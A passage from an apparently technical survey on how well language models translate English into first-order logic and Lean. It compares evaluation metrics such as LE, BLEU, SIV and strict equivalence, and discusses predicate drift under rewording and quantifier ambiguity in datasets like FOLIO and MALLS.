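∀x ((EasternWildTurkey(x) ∨ … ∨ OcellatedWildTurkey(x)) → WildTurkey(x))

This means that anything of one of the six types is a wild turkey. The prover would then return these verdicts:

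| Conclusion | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey | True | Unknown |
| Tom is an Eastern wild turkey | False | False |
| Joey is a wild turkey | Unknown | Unknown |

The faulty translation produces the right label for two of the three conclusions. The label for the conclusion about the Eastern wild turkey depends only on the premise that denies it. No premise mentions Joey, so almost any formulas would leave the conclusion about Joey undecided. In FOLIO's test set, 61 of the 226 conclusions have the label Unknown, so a translator whose formulas never proved or disproved a conclusion would still score 27%.

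The conclusion about the Ocellated wild turkey shows the opposite problem. It depends on all the premises, so one mistranslation is enough to make a model fail. About 93% of GPT-4's translated stories had valid syntax, so most of its failures had other causes, but its score of 52% doesn't show how many sentences it got wrong. FOLIO leaves a more reliable measure to future work. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues suggest testing several conclusions that depend on different premises, which would at least narrow down where an error is.

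*Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to everyday inferences. Its entailment preservation rate (EPR) is the share of arguments for which a prover can derive the conclusion from the translated premises, or refute it if the premises contradict it. Since contradictory formulas entail everything, a proof counts only if it uses every premise and the conclusion introduces no new names or predicates. GPT-4o scored 2.9%, 1.1% and 1.5% on three datasets. When it produced 16 translations of each sentence, and an argument counted if any combination of them gave a proof, it scored 8% to 13%.

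Reasonable translations can also lead to failed proofs, so these figures don't mean that nearly all the translations were wrong. GPT-4o translated each sentence separately, and a proof fails if one formula has the predicate ash and another has ashCloud, even when each formula is reasonable. Many of the arguments also aren't strictly valid. In one, the premises are that hunting is a method of obtaining food and that animals need food to survive, and the conclusion is that some animals must hunt to survive. The premises don't rule out other ways of getting food, so a faithful translation can't lead to a proof, and EPR counts it as a failure. Training a model to raise its EPR, as Lee and colleagues did, may therefore reward it for adding assumptions to the premises.

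### The truth-table score

Yang and colleagues wanted to measure how close a formula is to its reference, partly so that they could use the result as a reward in training. Despite its name, their logical equivalence (LE) score does not test for logical equivalence in first-order logic. A program calculates it as follows:

1. It pairs each predicate in the reference with one in the translation, looking for the pairing that gives the highest score. If one formula has more predicates, it adds dummies to the other.
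2. It lists every combination of true and false for the pairs.
3. It works out the truth value of both formulas for each combination, leaving out the quantifiers.
4. The score is the share of combinations for which the two values agree.

Brunello and colleagues show what goes wrong with an example like one in the MALLS paper, "Every country located in EU is an EU country":

Reference: ∀x ((Country(x) ∧ InEU(x)) → EUCountry(x))

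Translation: ∀y (CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

The translation is correct, though it divides the sentence into predicates differently. The program pairs InEU with CountryInEU, EUCountry with EUCountry, and Country with a dummy. This gives eight combinations:

| Country / dummy | InEU / CountryInEU | EUCountry | Reference | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | true | true |
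| false | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | **true** | **false** |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| true | false | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | false | false |
| true | true | true | true | true |

The formulas agree in seven of eight rows, so a correct translation scores 0.875. They differ in the row for something that is in the EU but is not a country, such as the Eiffel Tower. The Eiffel Tower is not a "country in the EU" either, so the disagreement comes from pairing two predicates with different meanings. The table also includes impossible cases, such as an EU country that is not a country.

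Now suppose a model uses the reference's predicates but writes "there exists" instead of "for all":

∃x ((Country(x) ∧ InEU(x)) → EUCountry(x))

Like FOLIO's faulty formula about musicians, this one is true in almost any situation. Because the program leaves out the quantifiers, this wrong translation has the same truth table as the reference and scores 1.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, confirmed the problem on a larger scale. The average LE score was still 0.99 when they swapped the quantifiers in reference formulas from MALLS, and also when they replaced all the names and predicates with single letters. The score therefore barely depends on whether a model chose the right names and predicates.

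An average LE score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the translations are correct. In a later test by Suo and Emami, badly broken translations had an average LE score of 71%.

### Overlap in symbols and structure

BLEU, a measure from research on translation between human languages, counts the short runs of symbols that two texts share. Brunello and colleagues calculated a BLEU score of only 0.18 for the correct translation of the sentence about EU countries. In Thatikonda and colleagues' experiment, formulas with swapped quantifiers scored 0.94 on MALLS, because only about one symbol had changed. BLEU is also sensitive to notation. When Suo and Emami printed reference formulas in a different but equivalent form, the average score was 0.485.

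Yang and colleagues knew that BLEU does not measure logical equivalence (LE). They still gave BLEU a 30% weight in their training reward, with 70% for LE, to encourage the model to take the right names from the sentence. Neither score does much to discourage a wrong quantifier.

Other measures compare formulas as graphs, whose parts are predicates and the links between them. In *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) trained a small language model whose formulas overlapped with the references by 88% on average, but the theorem prover Vampire found only 69% of the formulas equivalent to their references. Overlap also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Adding that someone jumped *high* gives a score of 0.5, and so does confusing the eater with the thing eaten.

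BERTScore compares texts by converting them into lists of numbers, as embedding models do. Thatikonda and colleagues had o3-mini rank translations that GPT-4o had produced, and found that BERTScore's rankings agreed fairly well with o3-mini's and were the closest to them, while LE's were the furthest away. But BERTScore stayed at 0.99 when the researchers swapped quantifiers, which is one of the most serious translation errors.

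### Strict equivalence

Brunello and colleagues avoid these problems by counting a formula as correct only if Z3 finds it equivalent to the reference. This test accepts a formula that looks different but has the same meaning, and it rejects one with a swapped quantifier. Small models scored between 72% and 94% on it. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues recommend using this test alone, with a supplied vocabulary.

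The main drawback of testing for logical equivalence is that it is all-or-nothing. A formula that omits one adjective scores zero, the same as nonsense, which makes the test a poor guide for training a model or deciding which errors to fix first. Suo and Emami tried giving half credit when only one of the two formulas entails the other, but mild and severe errors all scored 0.5 in their main test.

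### Quizzing a formula with a prover

Suo and Emami's own measure, Structural Inference Verification (SIV), gives partial credit by testing what a translation entails. It uses two sets of formulas, called probes, which a program derives from the reference:

- **Positive probes** follow from the reference, so a correct translation must entail them. The program makes them by dropping parts of the reference. A translation that leaves something out will fail some of them.
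- **Contrastive probes** are stronger than the reference or contradict it, so a correct translation must not entail them. The program makes them with ten kinds of edit, such as changing a quantifier, and keeps only those that Vampire confirms. A translation that adds something may entail some of them.

Let P be the number of positive probes, T the number of these that the translation entails, and W the number of contrastive probes that it wrongly entails. Recall is T/P, and precision is T/(T + W). The score is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

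SIV = 2T / (T + P + W)

Suo and Emami illustrate this with the FOLIO sentence "Holding companies hold several companies":

Reference: ∀x (HoldingCompany(x) → ∃y (Company(y) ∧ Holds(x, y)))

Wrong translation: ∀x (HoldingCompany(x) → ∀y (Company(y) → Holds(x, y)))

The wrong translation means that every holding company holds every company. SIV has six probes for this sentence:

| Probe, in English | Should the translation entail it? | Does it? |
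|---|---|---|
| For every holding company, some company exists | yes | yes |
| Every holding company holds some company | yes | yes |
| Every holding company holds every company | no | **yes** |
| Some one company is held by every holding company | no | **yes** |
| Everything holds some company | no | no |
| No holding company holds any company | no | no |

(These results assume that holding companies and companies exist.)

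The translation entails both of the positive probes and two contrastive ones, so its score is 2×2 / (2 + 2 + 2), or 0.667. The same translation scores 0.75 on LE, 0.76 on BLEU, 0.87 on BERTScore and 0.94 on Smatch++, a graph measure. Unlike a single score, the probes it fails also show what is wrong with the translation.

The example also shows how much SIV depends on the reference. "Several" means more than one, but the reference requires only one company. A translation that requires two different companies would be closer to the English. It would give the right result on all six probes and score 1, the same as the reference, so the scores would not show which is better. Under strict equivalence, the better translation would count as wrong.

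An omission lowers the score because the translation entails fewer of the positive probes. "Every car has a black, round wheel" has five positive probes, and a translation that leaves out "black" entails only three of them. Its score is 2×3 / (3 + 5 + 0), or 0.75.

### Does the score follow the size of the error?

To test this, Suo and Emami made 372 variants of FOLIO formulas, used Vampire to check how each one related to its reference, and sorted them into four levels. Average scores were as follows:

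| Variant | SIV | LE | Smatch++ | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Adds something | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Leaves something out | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Leaves something out and breaks the main structure | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

Among the variants with errors, the severity of the error explained 80% of the variance in SIV scores, but at most 17% of the variance in any other measure's scores. Smatch++, BLEU and BERTScore gave the worst variants higher scores than those that only left something out. Changing the outermost quantifier can make a formula badly wrong while altering only one symbol, whereas dropping a detail removes several symbols.

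Suo and Emami defined the severity levels themselves, by changes in logical structure, and some of their edits resemble SIV's probes. The resemblance accounts for little of the result, because severity still explained 76% of the variance when they kept only the kinds of edit that SIV doesn't use. The score of 0.93 for variants that add something is a more serious concern for anyone checking arguments. An overly strong premise can let a prover reach a conclusion that the text doesn't support, yet it lowers the SIV score only slightly because the formula still entails everything it should.

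There is less evidence from real translations. Of the 434 translations in the expert audit, 185 had a vocabulary compatible with the reference, and only 10 of these were wrong. SIV scored a correct translation above a wrong one in about 84% of pairs (counting ties as half), compared with 81% for Smatch++, 80% for LE and 79% for strict equivalence. With so few errors, SIV's lead over Smatch++ and LE could be chance. SIV did show a wider gap between correct translations and those with major errors, averaging 0.80 for the former and 0.20 for the latter, while LE averaged 0.89 and 0.62.

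In the audit, one model also translated "if" as "if and only if", and SIV gave the result a perfect score because no probe tested for that error. Adding such a probe lowered the score only to 0.889.

### Vocabularies and alternative translations

None of these measures assesses how good the vocabulary is. Strict equivalence normally takes it as given, and entailment labels show only whether the predicates were good enough for particular conclusions. SIV matches a model's predicates to the reference's by similarity and flags a translation when it can't match the important ones. The flag is essential because correct translations with a different vocabulary scored only 0.29 on average in the audit. Researchers could judge a vocabulary by how well it works for some further task, but Brunello and colleagues point out that they would first need a way to score translations into that vocabulary.

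A related problem is that some sentences have several correct formulas. If the reference for "Every student passed some exam" has a separate predicate for exams, a translation that uses the single predicate PassedSomeExam fails strict equivalence and, by the calculation above, gets an LE score of 7/8. Suo and Emami acknowledge that SIV doesn't account for such alternative ways of dividing up a concept either. A background axiom can link the predicates, but someone has to write one for each new pair of vocabularies.

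The difficulty remains even with a compatible vocabulary. In the audit of 185 translations, strict equivalence accepted only 58% of those that Suo and Emami counted as correct. Faulty references probably explain some of the rejections, and the expert did not review every translation in the audit. Still, a single reference formula seems too narrow a standard for many sentences, and an ambiguous sentence needs at least one reference for each reading.

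## Whether rewording changes the translation

Researchers can test a translator without a reference formula by having it translate two sentences that mean the same and checking whether the resulting formulas are equivalent. For example, the sentences could be "Every guest who gets in has a ticket" and "No guest gets in without a ticket". Few studies of translation into first-order logic run this test directly. Most reword a whole problem and check whether a solver still returns the right entailment label.

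### Explicit and indirect wording

*From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a solver reached the right answer from formulas written by GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper calls this translation accuracy, though it is scored on whole problems.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about the order of objects | 96.0% | 89.6% |
| PrOntoQA | 90.5% | 87.8% |
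| ProofWriter | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| FOLIO | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| Law school admission puzzles | 43.0% | 40.4% |

PrOntoQA and ProofWriter come from templates that state the logic outright, while people wrote the sentences in FOLIO and the law school puzzles. The paper concludes that models cope with explicit logical wording and struggle when the logic is indirect. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, sentence length and the number of faulty labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

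The group responded by translating only part of the text. A filter selects sentences with explicit patterns, such as "if", "and" and "or". The model translates these sentences, checks each formula against its sentence, and leaves anything doubtful in English. GPT-4 left 37% of the law school puzzles in English and 21% of FOLIO, but less than 3% of the ordering puzzles.

Selective translation scored 4.7 points higher on average than translating everything, and 7.2 points higher than translating nothing. However, a solver can't process the sentences left in English, so the language model does the reasoning itself, working backwards from the conclusion. The system therefore produces no machine-checked proof, which was the main reason for translating.

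### How a synonym breaks a proof

Rewording can do damage even when every sentence is explicit. Take this argument:

All lawyers have passed an exam. Ana is an attorney. Therefore Ana has passed an exam.

A model that follows the wording of each sentence writes:

∀x (Lawyer(x) → PassedExam(x))

Attorney(Ana)

Therefore: PassedExam(Ana)

As with GPT-3.5's FourSides and FourSided, the prover treats Lawyer and Attorney as unrelated. It cannot rule out a case where Ana is an attorney, is not a lawyer and has passed nothing, so the verdict is Uncertain. Using Lawyer in both premises would repair the argument, as would adding the background axiom ∀x (Attorney(x) → Lawyer(x)).

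Splitting one concept into two predicates, an error that can be called predicate drift, can make a valid argument unprovable but can't make an invalid one provable. This is because any proof that works with two separate predicates still works when one replaces the other throughout. Merging two concepts into one predicate, however, can make an invalid argument provable, as when DeepSeek-R1 used the same predicate for winning the most medals in Tokyo and for winning the most at the last Games.

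### Stories with varied wording

The same group measured how much drift matters. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, first reworded problems by hand, with at most two changes in each, and had GPT-4 translate them. The average loss of accuracy depended on the kind of change:

- 27 points for replacing an explicit mention with a pronoun or an indirect description
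- 22 points for synonyms
- 13 points for changing a word's part of speech
- 11 points for restructuring a phrase or clause, such as turning active into passive

A program then automates the rewording. It finds every expression that occurs more than once in a problem and collects alternatives, mostly from databases of synonyms and paraphrases. It keeps a reworded sentence only if an embedding model rates its similarity to the original at 0.90 or higher. A language model then picks the combination of sentences with the least repetition.

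| Dataset | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, reworded | DeepSeek-V3, original | DeepSeek-V3, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.8% | 44.2% | 72.5% | 22.1% |
| ProverQA | 86.8% | 58.2% | 85.8% | 50.9% |
| ProofWriter (with Prover9) | 95.5% | 65.4% | 99.2% | 53.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 90.5% | 46.4% | 87.8% | 57.2% |

GPT-4 used an average of 0.02 surplus predicates per concept on the original FOLIO stories and 0.34 on the reworded ones. Syntax errors hardly increased on most datasets, so the solver usually ran the formulas and returned a wrong verdict without warning.

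Existing pipelines did not solve the problem. On reworded FOLIO, CLOVER scored 37.7% with GPT-4, worse than translating directly. Even with DeepSeek-R1, it scored only 32.9%. Its common vocabulary evidently doesn't ensure that synonyms share a predicate.

These losses are real only if the rewording preserved the meaning. Annotators and two language models rated the reworded problems' similarity to the originals between 4.2 and 4.9 out of 5 on average, and people answered at least 94% of the questions correctly in either version. But people can infer the intended meaning from imprecise wording, and a high similarity score is only weak evidence that the meaning is unchanged. For example, "Every car has four wheels" and "Every vehicle has four wheels" are similar sentences, but a bicycle disproves only the second.

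Drift alone also can't account for the lowest scores. Roughly a third of FOLIO's conclusions are labeled Unknown, and drift can't turn those into wrong answers, so DeepSeek-V3's score of 22.1% must also reflect other failures, such as formulas that the solver couldn't run or sentences whose meaning had changed.

*LGMT* (2026), a method for testing how reliably models reason, rewrites formulas using rules that guarantee equivalence, such as replacing φ → ψ with ¬φ ∨ ψ. But these rules don't change the predicates, so they can't reveal drift in them.

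The reworded stories are also close to a worst case, because the procedure deliberately avoids repetition, whereas someone writing a careful argument tends to repeat the key terms. In ProofWriter problems, accuracy fell gradually as Li and colleagues reworded more sentences, so light rewording did less harm. The newest model they tested dates from early 2025, and current models may well use predicates more consistently.

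### Renaming and padding

Consistently renaming things in a problem does little harm to its translation. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested five open models on 81 FOLIO problems in which other researchers had replaced the key nouns with implausible ones, making the premises absurd but leaving the logic unchanged. With LINC, the models' accuracy changed by less than five points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. When the same models answered directly, without a prover, they lost between 11 and 41 points.

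This supports the idea that using a prover keeps what a model has learned about the world from affecting the reasoning. LINC's accuracy varied less than chain of thought's between the original and renamed problems, but it was 60–70% on the originals, compared with 88–93% for chain of thought, and it was also lower on the renamed problems with every model.

Irrelevant text is more of a problem. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, put extra sentences in front of short true-or-false problems from a dataset called LogicBench. Averaged over seven models, accuracy without a prover stayed between 73% and 74%, while accuracy with translation fell by 4 to 11 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the result depended on what the researchers added:

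- no extra sentences: 84%
- facts from Wikipedia: 82%
- truisms such as "True is not false": 79%
- sentences from FOLIO: 73%

The models seem to have left most of the Wikipedia sentences untranslated but tried to formalise anything that looked like logic, which often led to syntax errors. Wang and colleagues later found that models from 2025, by contrast, lost less accuracy to irrelevant material when they used a solver. The earlier weakness may have been temporary.

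Hoppe and colleagues also inserted a "not" into premises so that they contradicted common sense. This changes the meaning, so a good translation has to change too. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with translation fell from 84% to 64% without an increase in syntax errors, probably because the model often failed to carry the "not" over correctly. For checking arguments, this is worse than a syntax error because the formula states what people usually believe instead of what the author wrote.

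### Mathematical statements in Lean and Isabelle

Two studies of paraphrase test models that translate mathematics into the proof assistants Lean or Isabelle, rather than into first-order logic. Both proof assistants have large libraries of existing definitions. Code compiles when the proof assistant accepts it as well formed, but it may still be false or unfaithful to the original.

Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write English paraphrases of problems from two benchmarks, then translate them. When the models translated into Lean, the share of Claude's first attempts that compiled rose from 37% with the original wording to 45–47% with the paraphrases, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 10% to about 7%.

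Claude may have done better on the paraphrases because they were based on the formal statements rather than the original English, and so probably spelled out the logic more fully. Moore and Shah scored meaning only with BLEU, which can't establish whether a translation is faithful.

Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, controlled the rewording more tightly. They wrote 60 fixed rules that each change one feature of the English, for example by replacing "if P then Q" with "whenever P, Q", or "abelian group" with "commutative group". They applied the rules wherever they fit in 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 olympiad problems. A prover then tested whether the Lean statements from the original and reworded versions were equivalent.

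The paper reports that the four OpenAI models produced equivalent statements for 19–50% of the undergraduate pairs and 45–56% of the olympiad pairs. Repeating an identical request gave identical output, so chance variation doesn't explain the differences. The paper attributes most of the inconsistency to code that failed to compile. When both statements compiled, they were usually equivalent and often identical.

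The compile rates complicate this finding. For the undergraduate theorems they were:

| Model | Original compiles | Reworded compiles | Both compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.7% | 11.4% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 18.1% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| o1 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 12.0% | 6.8% |

The models mostly failed with either wording. Across both problem sets, rewording changed whether the code compiled in only about 3–11% of pairs, and it helped about as often as it hurt. A pair counts as equivalent only if both statements compile, yet the reported rates of equivalence are higher than the rates at which both compile, and the paper doesn't explain why. The study is therefore better evidence that these models wrote poor Lean code than that rewording made their translations worse.

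### Visible and invisible failures

Two of the study's examples show why it matters whether a failure stops the code from compiling. The first is the theorem that if a group has 132 elements, then it is not simple. When the theorem was reworded with "implies" instead of "if … then", o1 wrote SimpleGroup instead of IsSimpleGroup, the name in Lean's mathematical library, so the code did not compile. A user sees such an error immediately and can have the model try again.

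In the second example, a rule changed only "Prove that" to "We show that". The theorem is that for n > 1, the integers modulo n are not a group under multiplication. The model o3 translated the original wording as a claim that there is no group structure on this set, and the new wording as a claim that some element has no multiplicative inverse. Both versions compiled, so the user got no warning that the meaning had changed.

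The second version is the better translation, although Feng and colleagues count it as the failure because it is weaker than the first, which matches the benchmark's reference. The first rules out a group structure under any operation, which is false because the integers modulo n form a group under addition. The second rules out only a group structure under multiplication, which is true because 0 has no multiplicative inverse. Neither compiling the two versions nor comparing them with the reference could show which was wrong.

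Most first-order pipelines give even less warning than Lean, which rejects SimpleGroup because nobody has defined it. They accept any new predicate, so writing Attorney where the other formulas have Lawyer produces no error message. The ordering puzzles in Li and colleagues' test were an exception, and rewording them did produce more execution errors. This fits the explanation, because the solver for those puzzles requires the translator to define every variable before using it.

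### Fixing the vocabulary in advance

A first-order pipeline can get the same protection by fixing the vocabulary first and rejecting any symbol outside it. The tests that supplied a vocabulary did this, which is one reason their scores were high. For a new text, the vocabulary has to be created. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), the model generates the predicates for the whole problem before it writes any formulas. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which the model translates everything in one pass and is told to reuse existing predicates before adding new ones.

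An instruction may not be enough. Li and colleagues told models to use the same symbol for synonymous expressions and showed them examples, but accuracy on the reworded problems did not improve significantly. What worked was making the model keep an explicit table that lists the expressions for each concept next to a single symbol:

"lawyer", "attorney" → Lawyer(x)

When a new expression appears, the model adds it to an existing row of the table or starts a new row, and corrects earlier formulas if necessary. On reworded FOLIO, using the table raised GPT-4's score from 44.2% to 68.3% and DeepSeek-V3's from 22.1% to 61.3%. GPT-4 still scored below its 73.8% on the original wording.

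Keeping the table took 1.3 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.1 times as many output tokens. It also requires a capable model. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, fell from 42.9% to 24.0% on the original FOLIO stories when it had to keep a table, because it often got the format wrong. Training it on 600 examples fixed this.

Mistakes in the vocabulary are a more serious problem because they affect every formula that uses it. If a predicate is missing, the model can't faithfully express a sentence that needs it, as happened with some of the Texas rules that Amrollahi and colleagues tested. If the list merges two words that differ in meaning, the prover may find a proof that the text doesn't support. The table has a rule for partial overlap, which turns "popular show" into Popular(x) ∧ Show(x). The same rule would turn "fake diamond" into Fake(x) ∧ Diamond(x),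 which wrongly implies that a fake diamond is a diamond.

Checking sentences one at a time won't catch these mistakes. Clark and Katz's checker compares each formula with readings that a hand-written English grammar produces for the sentence. It can match "saw" with "see", but has no general way to match synonyms. It could therefore approve Lawyer in one premise and Attorney in the next, since each follows the wording of its own sentence. A person who knows the subject but has no training in logic can check the table instead, by judging whether the expressions listed in each row mean the same thing in this text.

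## Quantifiers the sentence does not state, and other ambiguities

"Birds can fly" contains no word such as "all" or "some", but a formula that translates it needs a quantifier. The translator has to choose one:

All birds: ∀x (Bird(x) → CanFly(x))

At least one bird: ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ CanFly(x))

Suppose Pip is a bird. The formula with ∀ then entails that Pip can fly, but the formula with ∃ does not, because the bird that can fly may be a different one. By itself, the formula with ∃ entails that at least one bird exists, which the formula with ∀ does not. Neither formula entails the other, so the translator can't choose the weaker one to be safe.

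"A child has a mother" poses the same choice:

Every child: ∀x (Child(x) → ∃y Mother(y, x))

Some child: ∃x (Child(x) ∧ ∃y Mother(y, x))

"A child has a mother" can be translated as a formula about every child or about at least one child. If Ben is a child, only the formula about every child proves that Ben has a mother. Most readers would choose that formula, but they rely on what they know about children, because "A child has a cold" has the same grammar and is about one child.

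"The cube is red" has at least three translations:

Some cube is red: ∃x (Cube(x) ∧ Red(x))

There is exactly one cube, and it is red: ∃x (Cube(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ ∀y (Cube(y) → y = x))

A cube that the text has already introduced is red: Red(c)

If b is a cube, the formula that requires exactly one cube entails that b is red. "Some cube is red" does not entail this, and Red(c) entails it only with the added premise that b and c are the same cube.

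Software detects the problem only when the quantifier is missing. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* lists a missing quantifier among the common syntax errors. For example, "Green people are blue" needs ∀x in front of Green(x) → Blue(x). If a model writes ∃x instead, the formula is wrong but grammatical, so the software accepts it.

### Six recurring ambiguities

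In their audit of FOLIO and MALLS, Brunello and colleagues counted a sentence as ambiguous if a translator using a fixed vocabulary could defend two or more non-equivalent formulas for it. They identified six recurring patterns of ambiguity and chose one reading for each to keep the corrected datasets consistent.

| Wording | Example | Reading adopted | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "some" with a plural | Some pets are not mammals | at least one pet | at least two pets |
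| "either … or" | Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds | not both | possibly both |
| list of options | Machine learning algorithms can be categorized as supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning | the categories may overlap | no overlap |
| "if" | An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission, pays no profits to owners and relies mainly on donations | these conditions are enough | they are enough and also required |
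| "the" | The cube is red | some cube is red | the only cube is red |
| "a" | A child has a mother | every child | one particular child |

(For "the" and "a", the context can override the adopted reading.)

Each choice affects what a prover can derive. Suppose an organization has a charitable mission but is funded by government grants. If the listed conditions are necessary, it is not a non-profit. If they are only sufficient, the sentence does not determine whether it is one. The MALLS reference for the sentence about relaxing vacations is wrong on either reading of "if", because it contains only the reverse condition.

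Background knowledge sometimes makes the choice between inclusive and exclusive "or" unimportant. Nothing is both a monkey and a bird, so a person gets the same information from either reading of the sentence about Peter's pets. A prover does only if someone adds that fact as an axiom. The choice matters more in FOLIO's story about a school club, whose members "either" perform in talent shows often "or" are inactive and disinterested members of the community. A prover needs the "not both" reading to conclude that a member who performs often isn't an inactive and disinterested member of the community.

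The adopted readings are partly arbitrary. The audit treats "either … or" as excluding overlap and a list of options as allowing it. It flags "some" with a plural noun because FOLIO's annotators sometimes read it as requiring one thing and sometimes two.

By this definition, 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries are ambiguous, compared with 8.4% of a sample from the Grade Grinder corpus. MALLS probably has the highest rate because its sentences stand alone and many state general rules using "a" or "if".

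The rates are uncertain because the two reviewers disagreed about ambiguity in 10.2% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS entries, and settled these cases by discussion. In FOLIO, they disagreed on about 28 entries and eventually counted 49 as ambiguous. Each reviewer also checked entries the other had already marked, so fully independent judgements might have differed more. Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that other criteria would be equally defensible.

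Ambiguity also lowers the scores of good translators. On MALLS, Gemma 4 31B matched 93.9% of the corrected references for unambiguous entries, compared with 86.0% overall. The gap on FOLIO was about as large. By subtraction, the model matched the reference on about 40 of the 51 ambiguous entries in MALLS but only 17 of the 49 in FOLIO. Some of the mismatches were presumably defensible readings that the reference did not contain. But an entry in FOLIO can be a whole story, which gives a model more chances to make ordinary mistakes. The two weaker models in the audit scored about three points lower on the unambiguous MALLS entries than on all of them, so ambiguity did not lower their scores there.

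### A turtle has a shell and can swim

The instructions given to the people who checked the MALLS test set built the problem of unstated quantifiers into the dataset. Brunello and colleagues report that the instructions call for ∀ when a sentence says "every" or "for all", and ∃ when it says "some" or "there exists". If a sentence has no such words, "using either ∀ or ∃ is fine".

The instructions illustrate this with "A turtle has a shell and can swim", and accept all of these formulas:

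∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))

∃x (Turtle(x) → (Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)))

∃x (Turtle(x) ↔ (Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)))

The natural translation is a statement about all turtles:

∀x (Turtle(x) → (Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)))

The table shows which formulas are true in four small worlds.

| What the world contains | ∃ with ∧ | ∃ with → | ∃ with ↔ | ∀ with → |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal turtle and one that can't swim | true | true | true | false |
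| A turtle without a shell, and a chair | false | true | true | false |
| Only a chair | false | true | true | true |
| Only a water snail with a shell that can swim | false | true | false | true |

No two columns are the same, so no two of the formulas are equivalent. A chair is enough to make the version with → true, as with FOLIO's formula about musicians, and it also makes the version with ↔ true. Both versions can therefore be true when no turtle has a shell. The version with ∧ requires a turtle that fits the description, but one is enough. Even with the added premise that Toto is a turtle, none of the three accepted formulas proves that Toto can swim.

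Some translations in MALLS use "every" where the sentence means "some", and others do the reverse. "A child plays with a toy in a playground" became a statement about every child, while "Birds can fly, while fish can swim, and elephants can neither fly nor swim" became a statement about some birds, fish and elephants. A checker who followed the instructions had no reason to correct either. Training a translator on MALLS therefore exposes it to similar sentences translated with different quantifiers. The similarity score used for MALLS can't reveal the problem because it ignores quantifiers.

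### The order of "every" and "some"

Even when a sentence states its quantifiers, their order can be unclear. Clark and Katz use the example "Every student read a book":

Possibly different books: ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))

The same book: ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only students, Ana has read only *Emma*, and Ben has read only *Dune*. The formula that allows different books is true because each student has read something, but the formula that requires the same book is false because no book has two readers. "Ana and Ben have read a book in common" therefore follows only from the formula that requires the same book.

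If all the students read the same book, then each of them read a book, so the same-book formula entails the other, but not vice versa. A cautious way to test an argument is therefore to give each premise its weaker reading and the conclusion its stronger one. If the proof succeeds, it also succeeds with every other combination of readings. The method works for most of the ambiguities in the audit's catalogue. For example, "A or B, but not both" entails "A or B, possibly both", and "at least two" entails "at least one". It doesn't work for "birds can fly", where neither formula entails the other.

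English word order does not reliably show quantifier scope. "A girl saw every boy" can mean that one girl saw them all, or that each boy was seen by some girl, not necessarily the same one. Clark and Katz's checker accepts a formula that matches any reading the grammar allows. Of 3,000 translations by small models, it accepted ten that the benchmark counts as wrong. Five gave sentences like "A girl saw every boy" the second reading. The other five took "Some A is not P" to mean that no A is P. The grammar permits that reading, but people hardly ever intend it, so a checker that accepts every grammatical reading can accept a formula that ordinary readers would reject.

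Other sentences are clear, and the model simply gets the scope wrong, meaning the part of the formula that a quantifier covers. Kim and colleagues include this in their list of error types. For example, "If everyone pays, the trip goes ahead" should be:

(∀x Pays(x)) → GoesAhead(trip)

Moving one bracket gives the much stronger premise ∀x (Pays(x) → GoesAhead(trip)), which means that the trip goes ahead if anyone pays.

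Brunello and colleagues note in their survey that quantifier structure is widely believed to be the hardest part of a formula to get right. The available figures only limit how often current models get it wrong:

- Of the 29 errors that Suo and Emami confirmed in 434 translations, 15 concerned vocabulary or the meaning of "if". At most 14 translations, or about 3%, therefore had a confirmed quantifier error. But they were translations of FOLIO premises, which almost never contain two quantifiers.
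- o3-mini's 94% on the Grade Grinder sentences is more informative, because 18% of those formulas contain two quantifiers. Even if all the model's failures involved two quantifiers, it got about two-thirds of those sentences right, and the true share is probably much higher.
- Legal texts seem to be harder. *Know Your Limits* (2026) lists misused quantifiers and wrongly scoped variables among the common faults when DeepSeek, GPT and Qwen models write Z3 code from such texts.

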